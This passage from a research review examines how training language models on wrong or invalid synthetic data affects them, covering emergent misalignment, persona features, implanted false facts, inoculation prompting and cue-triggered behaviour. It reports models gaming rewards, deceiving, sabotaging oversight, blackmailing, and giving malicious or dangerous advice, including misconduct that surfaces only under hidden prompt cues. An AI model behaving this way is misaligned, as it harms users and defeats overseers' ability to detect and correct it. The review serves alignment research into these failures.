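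Wrong solutions are more useful when training marks them as wrong. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) used them as the rejected answers in preference training. But simply pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one did not improve on ordinary fine-tuning. Training on such a pair makes every step of the correct solution more likely, including any bad ones, and every step of the incorrect one less likely, including the good ones.

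They got much better results by finding the step where a solution went wrong. From each step, they had the model finish the solution several times and recorded how often it reached the right answer. The change in that success rate is the step's advantage:

advantage of step i = (success rate after step i) − (success rate before step i)

If 80% of attempts to finish a solution succeed from just before a step and 10% succeed from just after it, the step's advantage is −0.7, and the solution probably failed there. Training the model against incorrect solutions up to their weakest step worked as well as using eight times as much correct synthetic data. The same idea could apply to a hospital record with one impossible date, where penalizing the whole record would also penalize a correct diagnosis.

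Setlur and colleagues also took solutions that ended with the right answer and inserted steps that usually lead to failure, without marking them as bad. A check on the final answer would have accepted all of these solutions, but a model trained on them did worse than the model that had supplied the bad steps, and often produced more such steps.

They ruled out plain fine-tuning on wrong solutions because they expected it to teach more errors, whereas Li, Cao and colleagues later found only a modest loss. The findings may be compatible, because a long solution with a wrong answer can contain many correct steps, and random digits don't favour any particular mistake. Setlur and colleagues inserted bad steps that the model already tended to produce, so training reinforced them. Maths scores also don't measure other kinds of damage, including the broad misconduct that sometimes follows training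 on wrong answers.

### Implausible facts

Whether a model retains an error also depends on how strongly the error conflicts with what the model has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (*Believe It or Not*, 2025) tested this with 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news to blatant nonsense. For each fact, they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents that presented it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They then checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, maintained it when challenged, and represented it internally the way it represents true statements.

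Models learned most of the plausible falsehoods they were trained on. A model trained to say that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F applied the higher temperature in related tasks. Such falsehoods usually persisted even when the model was warned that it had just been trained on something false, or when it debated a second model that pointed out contradictions.

Training on blatant falsehoods had a less robust effect. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A model fine-tuned on impossible hospital dates might similarly write such dates when filling in a record but spot them when reviewing one, though nobody seems to have tested this.

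The comparison is limited because 40,000 documents supported each false fact, whereas invalid records are usually mixed with valid ones that contradict them. A false general claim also differs from an impossible record. Still, the results suggest that a model learns a violation more easily when it hasn't already learned the rule. For example, most language models have learned that people arrive before they leave, but few will have learned which ward codes a particular hospital uses.

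Training on false documents can also affect unrelated judgements. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained 25 copies of a smaller model, each on 10,000 documents about a single false fact. They then asked the copies whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The average probability the copies gave to invented things being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343, while their confidence in real things stayed about the same.

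A model's stated view of a claim is also a poor predictor of how it will learn later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used synthetic documents to make a model approve of exploiting flaws in its tasks, but this did not have the intended effect on how the model generalised from later training.

### Surface cues in synthetic text

Synthetic text often has quirks that a model can learn along with the content. The documents Slocum and colleagues used contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The researchers suspect that this helped their probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to tell implanted facts from genuine ones. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in synthetic documents made at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They also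 found that models trained on documents without chat formatting sometimes failed to end their answers properly and continued into random text. One model did this in 2% to 10% of its answers.

If a cue appears mainly in records that break a rule, a model can learn to break that rule only when the cue is present. Sutradhar and Roger produced this effect on purpose by putting each false fact inside a special tag in the prompt, followed by a document that treated the fact as true. At the lowest of three learning rates (which set how much each training step changes the model), the model adopted a false fact when the tag contained it and answered as before without the tag. At both higher rates, the model gave false answers even without the tag.

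An accidental cue could work the same way. Suppose the swapped dates all come from one template, which begins every note with "Patient is a pleasant". A model trained on those notes might swap dates only after that phrase. A test on real notes without the phrase would not reveal the fault, and a successor trained on new synthetic notes could inherit it.

### When errors wash out and when they stick

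Two datasets with the same violation rate can have very different effects. Suppose 3% of the records in each have a discharge date before the admission date. In one dataset, the errors fall at random across all patients, and the model predicts readmission from age and diagnosis. Because it doesn't use the dates, the errors will probably have little effect on its predictions. Even a model that generates records would be trained on valid dates in 97% of cases for every kind of patient, and a low sampling temperature would make the errors rarer in its output.

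In the other dataset, the dates are swapped for every patient transferred from one particular clinic and for no one else. A model that learns to write records from this dataset sees no correct example for that clinic. Its general knowledge of time may still prevent some errors, but fine-tuning weakens that knowledge's effect each time the clinic appears. Once the swapped order becomes more likely than the correct one, sampling at a low temperature will not help. If the errors were in the clinic's own billing codes instead of the dates, the model would probably have no prior knowledge that could prevent them.

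## Does fine-tuning on wrong answers make a model misaligned?

The damage described so far is closely related to the errors in the training data. A model trained on swapped dates may write swapped dates, and one trained on wrong solutions may get a little worse at maths. In *Emergent Misalignment*, however, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They call such broad misconduct after training on narrowly bad examples "emergent misalignment". If ordinary wrong answers can cause it too, invalid synthetic data could make a model unsafe as well as inaccurate.

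### From insecure code to bad advice

The original dataset contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security hole the user had not asked for and was not warned about. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model fine-tuned on this dataset praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. A copy trained on secure answers to the same requests did none of this, and neither did a copy trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching.

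In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether wrong answers have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight domains: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, maths and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. One question is about nosebleeds after a sauna. The obviously wrong answer recommends more time in the sauna, and the subtly wrong one recommends a daily aspirin beforehand, which sounds more medical but would make bleeding worse.

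The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each version and asked each copy 44 unrelated questions. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. All the wrong-answer datasets made GPT-4o misaligned, to a similar degree and more than insecure code did, whereas the correct datasets did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

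Training on subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than training on obvious ones. The scoring may explain part of that difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the researchers discarded and replaced with new samples.

A model instructed to be wrong had written all of these answers, so they might carry traces of the instruction that a reader would miss. Wang and colleagues therefore also tried reinforcement learning, which uses no pre-written answers. They rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four domains. The model failed to learn the task in the health run, but broad misalignment still appeared in several of the others, so the effect does not require hidden traces in the text.

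### Wrong mathematics

Most of these datasets contain advice that could hurt somebody, so the harmfulness of the advice might contribute more to misalignment than its errors do. Maths helps to separate the two, because a wrong calculation breaks a rule without endangering anyone. Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment after fine-tuning on wrong maths answers as on other bad advice. However, some of those answers are false claims about methods rather than wrong calculations. One is the claim that Lagrange multipliers, a technique for optimising a function under a constraint, always find the global optimum.

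In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) used actual calculations. They had a model answer school-level word problems incorrectly, then rewrite each solution three times to make it more wrong. Another model rated how wrong each version was, and the researchers sorted the solutions into five levels. For a problem whose answer is 108, a solution at the mildest level reaches 110 after a small slip, while one at the highest level gets several of the problem's numbers wrong and reaches 240.

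They then fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, on each level. After training on the mildest errors, 4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. After training on the worst, over 60% were, though the model lost little general ability. Misalignment also rose as the errors got worse in trivia, cooking and sport. In trivia, a mild error was that the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, and an extreme one was that it floats in the Gulf of Mexico.

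Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from a conflict between what the model states and what it still represents as true. The fine-tuned models gave wrong answers in free text but still assigned more probability to the right option in multiple-choice questions. To test the idea, they trained models on a false outcome for each of 12 recent events. They generated the training answers either by telling a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it, or by giving it a detailed story of a world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these prompts before fine-tuning. For 11 of the 12 events, the answers based on a story caused less misalignment, and the models trained on them mostly came to represent the false outcome as true.

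If this explanation is right, blatant impossibilities are more dangerous than obscure ones. A model can probably recognise that a discharge before an admission is false, but it may learn a wrong ward code as true. That fits the finding by Slocum and colleagues that blatant falsehoods take hold less firmly than plausible ones. It fits less well with the OpenAI study, in which subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, although the two sets of answers also differed in style and potential harm.

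Another test of wrong maths gave a much weaker result. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets. They scored answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence, and counted those below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence as misaligned. After training on one set of wrong maths solutions, the average misalignment rate on Betley and colleagues' eight main questions was 0.00.

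The same models did get worse on a separate test of deception. Domingues and colleagues measure such changes as a share of the room left for deterioration:

Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is the rate of bad behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. The average Δ for deception was 0.31, which would raise a model's rate from 50% to about 65%. On the eight questions alone, the wrong maths would have seemed harmless. But the deception test compares answers with a reference, so a model that has become less accurate can look more deceptive. Domingues and colleagues checked for lost ability and doubt that it accounts for the shifts, but could not rule it out.

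Δ also varied widely between models. Averaged over all the datasets and behaviours, it ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The near-zero result may be weak evidence about newer models in general, because of how the researchers fine-tuned this one. They used LoRA, which saves compute by training only small add-on matrices, and in Qwen3.8-27B it changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers.

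*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Stopping training early avoided it in most cases and reduced performance on the intended task by less than 10%. But in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in all 11 models they tried, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Training settings and scoring rules differ across these studies, and either could explain much of the disagreement. A single misalignment rate therefore poorly predicts what another model would do with the same data.

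### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues trace the effect to characters that the model learned to imitate before fine-tuning. Its original training text includes villains, trolls and satirists as well as honest experts. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely. The model could learn the particular errors, but it could also become more like a character who would give such advice, and so pick up that character's other bad habits.

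They looked for such characters using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, in this case 2.1 million. They compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, and turned each one up. They then adjusted the strongest candidates in both directions. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

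They also found that turning up this feature in the original model lowered the training loss on every wrong-advice dataset and raised it on almost every correct one. Training on bad advice therefore directly favors strengthening the persona, even though nothing in the data requires general malice.

This account and the one based on disbelief may both be right. A model that already has the correct answer can reproduce a wrong one by imitating someone who lies. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that dishonesty, overconfidence and manipulativeness increased more than other traits inside their models.

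### How much bad data does it take?

Invalid synthetic records are usually mixed with valid ones, so it matters what share of the data is invalid. Wang and colleagues varied the share of incorrect examples while keeping the dataset at 6,000 examples. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure.

The toxic-persona feature became noticeably more active when just 5% of the examples were bad, for both health and code, while the models still scored 0% for misalignment. A model can therefore score 0% even though the bad examples have changed it, but it is unclear whether so small an internal change would ever matter in use.

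Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o in four domains: code, finance, health and law. They trained it on datasets that were 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% correct, each with 6,000 examples. The paper contradicts itself about the effect of small amounts of bad data:

| Part of the paper | Effect on performance in the domain | Effect on moral alignment |
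| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstract | "Dramatically" worse with 10–25% wrong data | None with 10–25% wrong data |
| Results | "Insignificant" with 10–25% wrong data | "Insignificant" with 10–25%; noticeable only above 75%, and never for code |
| Conclusion | A "dramatic drop" with 10% wrong data | A "dramatic drop" with 10% wrong data |

The results section is the best guide, because it agrees with the descriptions of the graphs. The alarming version also has a design problem. The point labelled 100% correct in the graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning, so the gap between 90% and 100% combines the effect of wrong answers with the effect of fine-tuning itself. Wang and colleagues avoided this by also fine-tuning on fully correct data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* has three authors, two of whom work for Invisible Technologies, a data-services company, which gives them a commercial interest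 in the conclusion that small amounts of bad data are ruinous.

Even the milder version differs from OpenAI's result for health, where misalignment began at 25% rather than above 75%. Ouyang and colleagues tested their models at a sampling temperature of 0, so they would probably have missed a malicious answer that ordinary sampling produces 5% of the time. They also used different training settings, so the two thresholds don't measure the same thing.

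There may be no single threshold for how much bad data causes misalignment, because the result depends on how closely the test resembles that data. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the same questions came with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

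The cue can be a topic as well as a format. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poisonous ingredients. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model answered the ordinary questions normally. But when they asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. *ContextLift* (2026) reports a similar pattern with diluted bad data. Without a cue, 1.7% to 2.4% of answers were misaligned, compared with 11.5% to 22.0% when the prompt included a cue from the training domain.

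Accidental errors can cluster in the same way, as when all the swapped dates come from one template or one clinic. But in the experiments with cues, the clustered examples were insecure, poisonous or otherwise bad advice. Those experiments show that a model's misconduct can go unseen until a cue appears, but not that training on impossible dates would cause misconduct.

### Can good data reverse it?

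Wang and colleagues took the copy of GPT-4o that had been trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code. About 120 examples lowered its misalignment score to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, lowering the score to 0.5%, although it came from a different domain. They call this emergent re-alignment. In a broader set of tests, some behaviours took longer to fade, and a few had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

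Training on good data afterward can also leave some misalignment that appears only under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the model looked almost completely aligned on the standard questions. When the prompt included the Python-string instruction, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned. This was about ten times the rate without the instruction, but much lower than the rates in the mixing experiments.

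The speed of re-alignment may also depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to re-align the model and even protect it against a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid re-alignment largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. They tested one model, mainly on one dataset, so this does not overturn the OpenAI result. However, it makes the figure of 120 examples hard to apply elsewhere, because a model can look better after learning a new style of answer.

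### Why the choice of examples matters

A mixing ratio treats all bad examples as equal. Paulo and colleagues tested that assumption with the OpenAI datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and estimated how much each training example contributed to its misconduct. The standard formula for such an estimate is

influence of example m = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓₘ

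∇ℓₘ is the gradient of the loss on example m, and training moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. ∇φ gives the direction that increases misaligned answers. H describes the curvature of the total loss, and its inverse adjusts for some directions being easier to move in than others. An example has high influence when training on it pushes the parameters towards misaligned answers. Computing H exactly takes too much computation for a language model, so the researchers used approximations and then checked the rankings by retraining.

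When the model was fine-tuned on the full set of wrong career advice, 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, while removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

The contrast was larger with very little training data. A model trained on one selection of 5% of the bad examples, about 295 of them, had a misalignment rate of about 20%, while training on another selection of the same size led to a rate of up to 60%. Two equally small sets of bad answers from the same source can therefore differ threefold in their effect. The result does not mean that a dataset with 5% bad answers will make 60% of a model's answers misaligned, because here the model trained on bad answers alone.

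Part of the difference comes from how well the model learned the bad advice. After training on the least influential fifth of the data, it gave bad advice within the original domain a little less than 80% of the time, compared with about 95% normally. Influential examples also tended to be moderately more overconfident and more clearly wrong. The researchers have no convincing explanation for the rest of the difference.

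The ranking also changes from model to model. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for car advice and sometimes negative for careers and education. A developer could not safely assume that examples with little effect on one model would have little effect on its successor.

### Deliberate errors and accidents

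Nearly all these experiments used answers that were deliberately bad, whereas a generator that puts a discharge before an admission does so by accident. The main difference is that the deliberate errors follow a consistent pattern. Bad health advice is repeatedly harmful, and deliberately wrong solutions always avoid the right answer. Accidental errors have no such pattern, and many of them are in the context or in a field that the model never has to predict. The share of bad data is a less important difference, since many table generators break rules in more than half of their records.

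In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested naturally occurring errors by fine-tuning GPT-4o on human-written data, including 5,039 poor answers to maths questions and 6,000 vulnerable functions from real software. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent. Among models below a set limit on incoherence, the misalignment rate was under 1% for every dataset. Bad datasets gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than good ones, and the toxic-persona feature remained mostly inactive.

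This is the most reassuring evidence on accidental errors, but models could become incoherent after only 5 to 10 training steps (320 to 640 examples at the study's usual batch size), and a model stopped that early may not have seen enough errors to change. The incoherence may also have come from the human style of the text. When GPT-4o lightly rewrote four of the datasets, models trained on the rewritten versions were more coherent and less misaligned. Synthetic data already has a model's style, so developers could train a model on it for longer before its answers became incoherent, and the errors would have more time to affect the model.

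The persona explanation might account for the difference, though this is only a conjecture. Suppose the model has learned to imitate a careless writer, who gets 5% of answers wrong, and a malicious writer, who gets 90% wrong. Scattered errors in 5% of a dataset fit the careless writer far better. But the probability of getting all of 20 answers about one clinic wrong is about 0.12 for the malicious writer and 10⁻²⁶ for the careless one.

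The model may instead attribute the dates to a software bug, a third possible explanation. A faulty program would also get all 20 dates wrong, but without malice, and pre-training text contains plenty of output from such programs. If the model treats the errors as a bug, fine-tuning on them should not make it malicious. Nobody seems to have tested this by fine-tuning one model on systematic but accidental errors and another on deliberate ones, with the same number of errors in the same places.

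## Does invalid data teach a model that rules are optional?

Nobody seems to have fine-tuned a model on records that are impossible but harmless, such as hospital stays that end before they begin, and then checked whether it ignores instructions or misbehaves in unrelated tasks. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on insecure code, exploited graders, odd tastes in music and invented stories, so most of the disagreement is about how far those results apply to records like these.

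### Four things the claim could mean

A model fine-tuned on hospital records in which many discharge dates come before the admission dates might simply copy the errors about as often as they occur in its data. It might acquire a false belief, for instance that a hospital stay can have a negative length. It might become more like the kind of author who would write such records, and pick up that author's other habits. Or it might learn that rules don't apply in certain settings, such as text that looks synthetic, and keep following them elsewhere.

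These hypotheses predict different behaviour:

| Hypothesis | Writing hospital records | Asked whether a patient can leave before arriving | Unrelated work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | Swaps dates | Says no | No change |
| False belief | Swaps dates | Says yes | No change outside hospitals |
| Author imitation | Swaps dates and makes other mistakes | Probably says no | Careless or malicious |
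| Local lapse | Swaps dates where the text looks synthetic | Says no in ordinary text | Worse only where the text looks synthetic |

More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model. Copying and false belief are accuracy problems. Invalid data can make a model unsafe only if something connects rules about what can happen (a discharge follows an admission) with rules about what the model should do. Author imitation would connect them, because an author who doesn't care about dates may not care about instructions either. A local lapse would too, if the model learned to ignore every kind of rule in the same setting.

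### From an error to an author

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the persona explanation to training in general. In their account, a model learns to imitate characters in the first stage of training, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which users talk to. To predict the effect of training on an example with input x and output y, they ask "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" Training on that example should make the Assistant more like that character.

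This can happen even when the content is harmless. One model that learned to use archaic bird names later gave the number of US states as 38, as if it were still the 19th century. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the theory explains.

A toy calculation shows how an error could change the picture of the author. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a careless author wrote the records and a 95% chance that a careful one did. The careless author gets half of all records wrong, and the careful one gets 2% wrong. After a single invalid record, the probability of the careless author is

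(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 0.025 / 0.044 ≈ 57%

All the numbers are invented, and training does not perform this calculation. But when careful authors rarely make an error, a single one can greatly lower the odds that the author is careful.

Valid records shift the odds back toward the careful author. If the next five records are valid, the probability of the careless author falls to about 4%, slightly below where it started. Over a long dataset, the careless author becomes the better explanation only if more than about 17% of the records are invalid. With scattered errors in 3% of a dataset, the careful author would still be much more likely. Many of the table generators that Stoian and colleagues tested produced invalid records at rates far above 17%.

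Carelessness still differs from treating rules as optional. Suppose a careless author and a defiant one, who knows the rule and ignores it, each get half the records wrong. Swapped dates can't show which author wrote the records, however many there are, because both explain the errors equally well. Now suppose the prompt states the rule, and the reminder cuts the careless author's error rate to 10% but leaves the defiant author's at 50%. Each further error is then five times as likely if the author is defiant. On this reasoning, an invalid answer is more worrying when the rule it breaks appears in the prompt.

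### The same code for a different reason

If a model's behaviour depends on what its training answers imply about their author, the same answers should have different effects when the request changes. The teaching control in Betley, Tan and colleagues' study fits this prediction, since it did not become broadly misaligned. They attributed this to the teacher's request, which explains the flaws without any malice on the assistant's part.

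Dubiński and colleagues later found that the request had hidden some of the damage. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the teaching dataset seven times and asked the models unrelated questions. With ordinary wording, almost none of the answers were misaligned. When each question was presented as preparation for a class, with a note that the purpose was legitimate, an average of 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. One model answered a question about gender roles by assigning women to the kitchen. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording, so the class wording alone did not cause the misalignment. The effect was much smaller in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

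Developers can also add such an explanation deliberately. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) begin every training example with a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove the instruction for testing. In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" answered in English when tested without it, often in capitals.

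They suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior in general. This fits the mathematics of the loss. In a choice between two answers, a training example pushes up the log-odds of its answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already assigns to that answer. An impossible date with a probability of 1% gets a push of 0.99. If a warning in the prompt raises that probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05.

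However, the warning has to describe the fault. For insecure code, an instruction that mentioned subtle errors prevented broad misalignment, while a similar one that left them out did not. Tan and colleagues also taught a model that a character called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob writes in Spanish. Instructions that relied on this knowledge worked only after the model had learned it. A vague note that some records "may be of mixed quality" might therefore have little effect on a model that doesn't connect it with swapped dates.

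### When cheating pays

Invalid data can also lead to reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task or grader instead of doing the task properly. If an agent has to close a hospital file with impossible dates and earns nothing for reporting the problem, it can score only by hacking.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied models that learned to hack rewards in a realistic training setup. According to a summary by Dubiński and colleagues, these models also became misaligned in other ways. Further safety training on conversations removed the misalignment in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model worked as an agent.

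Framing the hacks as permitted during training reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using the method to train its Claude models. But when MacDiarmid and colleagues rewrote the prompts in finished episodes to allow hacking and fine-tuned a model on those episodes, the model still became misaligned, especially in agentic tests. Dubiński and colleagues think the successful version benefited from training on the model's own attempts and from including its written reasoning. In their tests, each of these reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it.

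Wang and colleagues also trained a model that hacked rewards on real coding tasks. They found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. Differences in the tasks, models or tests could explain the conflicting results.

Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models on reward hacks that harmed nobody, and the models still became misaligned. Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect in GPT-4.1 and found that closely matched examples without the hacks did not cause it. Training data therefore does not need to contain real harm to cause broad misconduct. But a hack defeats the purpose of a task while appearing to complete it, which a reader could easily call dishonest. A swapped date does not suggest dishonesty unless the model gained something by swapping it.

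### Harmless but strange

The closest match to impossible but harmless records may be a dataset of unpopular tastes. Tan and colleagues paired questions about music, art and literature with very unpopular preferences, such as a liking for recorder solos played out of tune. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions after training on this dataset, but not after training on popular preferences. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced the effect, although nothing in the training answers is malicious. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model nevertheless treats the data as a sign of bad intent.

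Another explanation is that any strange answers weaken the usual assistant character, and some of the characters that replace it are unpleasant. If so, impossible dates could have the same effect. But a taste for bad recorder music is a personal trait, so it is stronger evidence of what a character is like than a wrong date on a form.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 confidently wrong answers to trivia questions. The prompt asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia, and for truthful and helpful responses to everything else. When the researchers kept that prompt and asked unrelated questions, 21.6% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned if another model had written the trivia answers used for training, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

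This is fairly strong evidence that harmless falsehoods can lead to misconduct, since the prompt permitted the falsehoods and told the model to behave well otherwise. This result and the earlier experiments with wrong maths solutions make it hard to argue that only dangerous content can misalign a model. In both cases, though, the answers were deliberately and consistently wrong.

### Fiction without harm

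Training on made-up stories can improve a model's behaviour, which suggests that unrealistic data is not itself the problem. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a base model (one that has not yet learned to be an assistant) on 14 million tokens of clearly fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and then on ordinary conversations. The resulting assistant misbehaved less in tests that tempt an AI to act unethically. With a larger set that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution, a model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

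Other unrealistic features were harmless too. When the researchers added irrelevant tools to training conversations without changing the users' requests, the models improved slightly faster on the same tests.

These results count against the idea that a model learns to disregard rules whenever its training data is artificial. They don't show that contradictions are harmless, because a story about an AI on a starship still follows its own premises, and the AI in these stories also followed its principles. Stories in which the AI behaved well but the plot made no sense would be a better comparison, but Kutasov and colleagues did not try any.

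They found some evidence that the answer matters more than the context around it. When they removed the step that revises the user's message from their pipeline for ethical dilemmas, the rate of misconduct rose from about 1% to 2%, which was within the margin of error. When they removed the step that rewrites the answer, it rose to 19%. Both steps concern quality rather than validity, but an impossible record may likewise do less damage in the context than in the answer.

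### Rules that lapse on cue

The local-lapse hypothesis depends on a model tying its behaviour to surface features of the text. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, show that this happens in ordinary models. They studied Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published all of its training data. About 250 examples taught it to reject false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model also learned to reject true claims in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing some of the rejections, or adding examples of true claims, reduced the problem.

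The model's wrong answers may not reflect a false belief. When Murray and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. It had evidently learned to contradict certain kinds of question but could still do the sum.

Tülu 3 may also be the nearest real case of training on impossible actions. In one of its maths datasets, 65% of the solutions use sympy, a Python module for algebra that the finished model cannot run. The model learned to write the code anyway and invent the results. It also learned to associate this habit with LaTeX, a typesetting format that appears in 23% of the prompts in that dataset and 0.07% of those in the other maths data. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to new questions without changing their meaning, the model used sympy 50% more often and got more answers wrong. Later reinforcement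 learning on maths did not remove the habit. This is good evidence that a model can copy a habit from its training data and repeat it more often when a cue is present, but Murray and colleagues did not check whether the model had become less honest elsewhere.

*Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* describes a controlled experiment that produced a more extreme separation. It used two sets of identical questions with different formatting tags, and reinforcement learning on either set reduced performance on the other to zero. The setup is deliberately artificial, but it shows that a model can lose an ability on questions with one tag while using it on the same questions with another.

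None of these cues was "this text looks synthetic", though tests by Kutasov and colleagues come closer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. So a model's behavior can depend on what kind of text it thinks it is in, although here the cause was a gap in safety training, not invalid data.

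Warnings can also become cues. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Every example carried the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler when they received that instruction, but almost never did without it. Even with the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", the models gave the name in a substantial share of answers.

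A warning about impossible dates might fail in the same way. If developers fine-tune a model on swapped dates with the note "Some of these dates are impossible", a hospital that later writes "Make sure that no dates are impossible" could cause the model to produce impossible dates. This is conjecture, and in a second experiment with a different instruction, only very similar wording brought the persona back.

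### How far the results carry over

Invalid data is a concern because training on harmless examples of odd tastes, wrong trivia and hacks produced misconduct that the examples didn't demonstrate. An impossible record has something in common with each of these datasets, since it is strange, wrong and harmless. A small number of examples can also be enough to establish a habit, as with the 250 rejections among the roughly 940,000 examples in Tülu 3's data.

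However, every one of those datasets shows a character doing something on purpose, whereas the obvious explanation for a swapped date is a typing mistake or a software fault. The experiments on teaching requests and permission suggest that an innocent explanation limits the spread, and swapped dates already have one.

Alignment research also gives some reason to doubt that a few bad records could reshape a model's character. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If the effects of deliberate training often stay narrow, the effects of accidental errors may too. But bad behaviour might spread further than good behaviour, and the persona explanation gives one reason why. If good behaviour holds only in narrow contexts,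 a bad habit could also take over in the many others.

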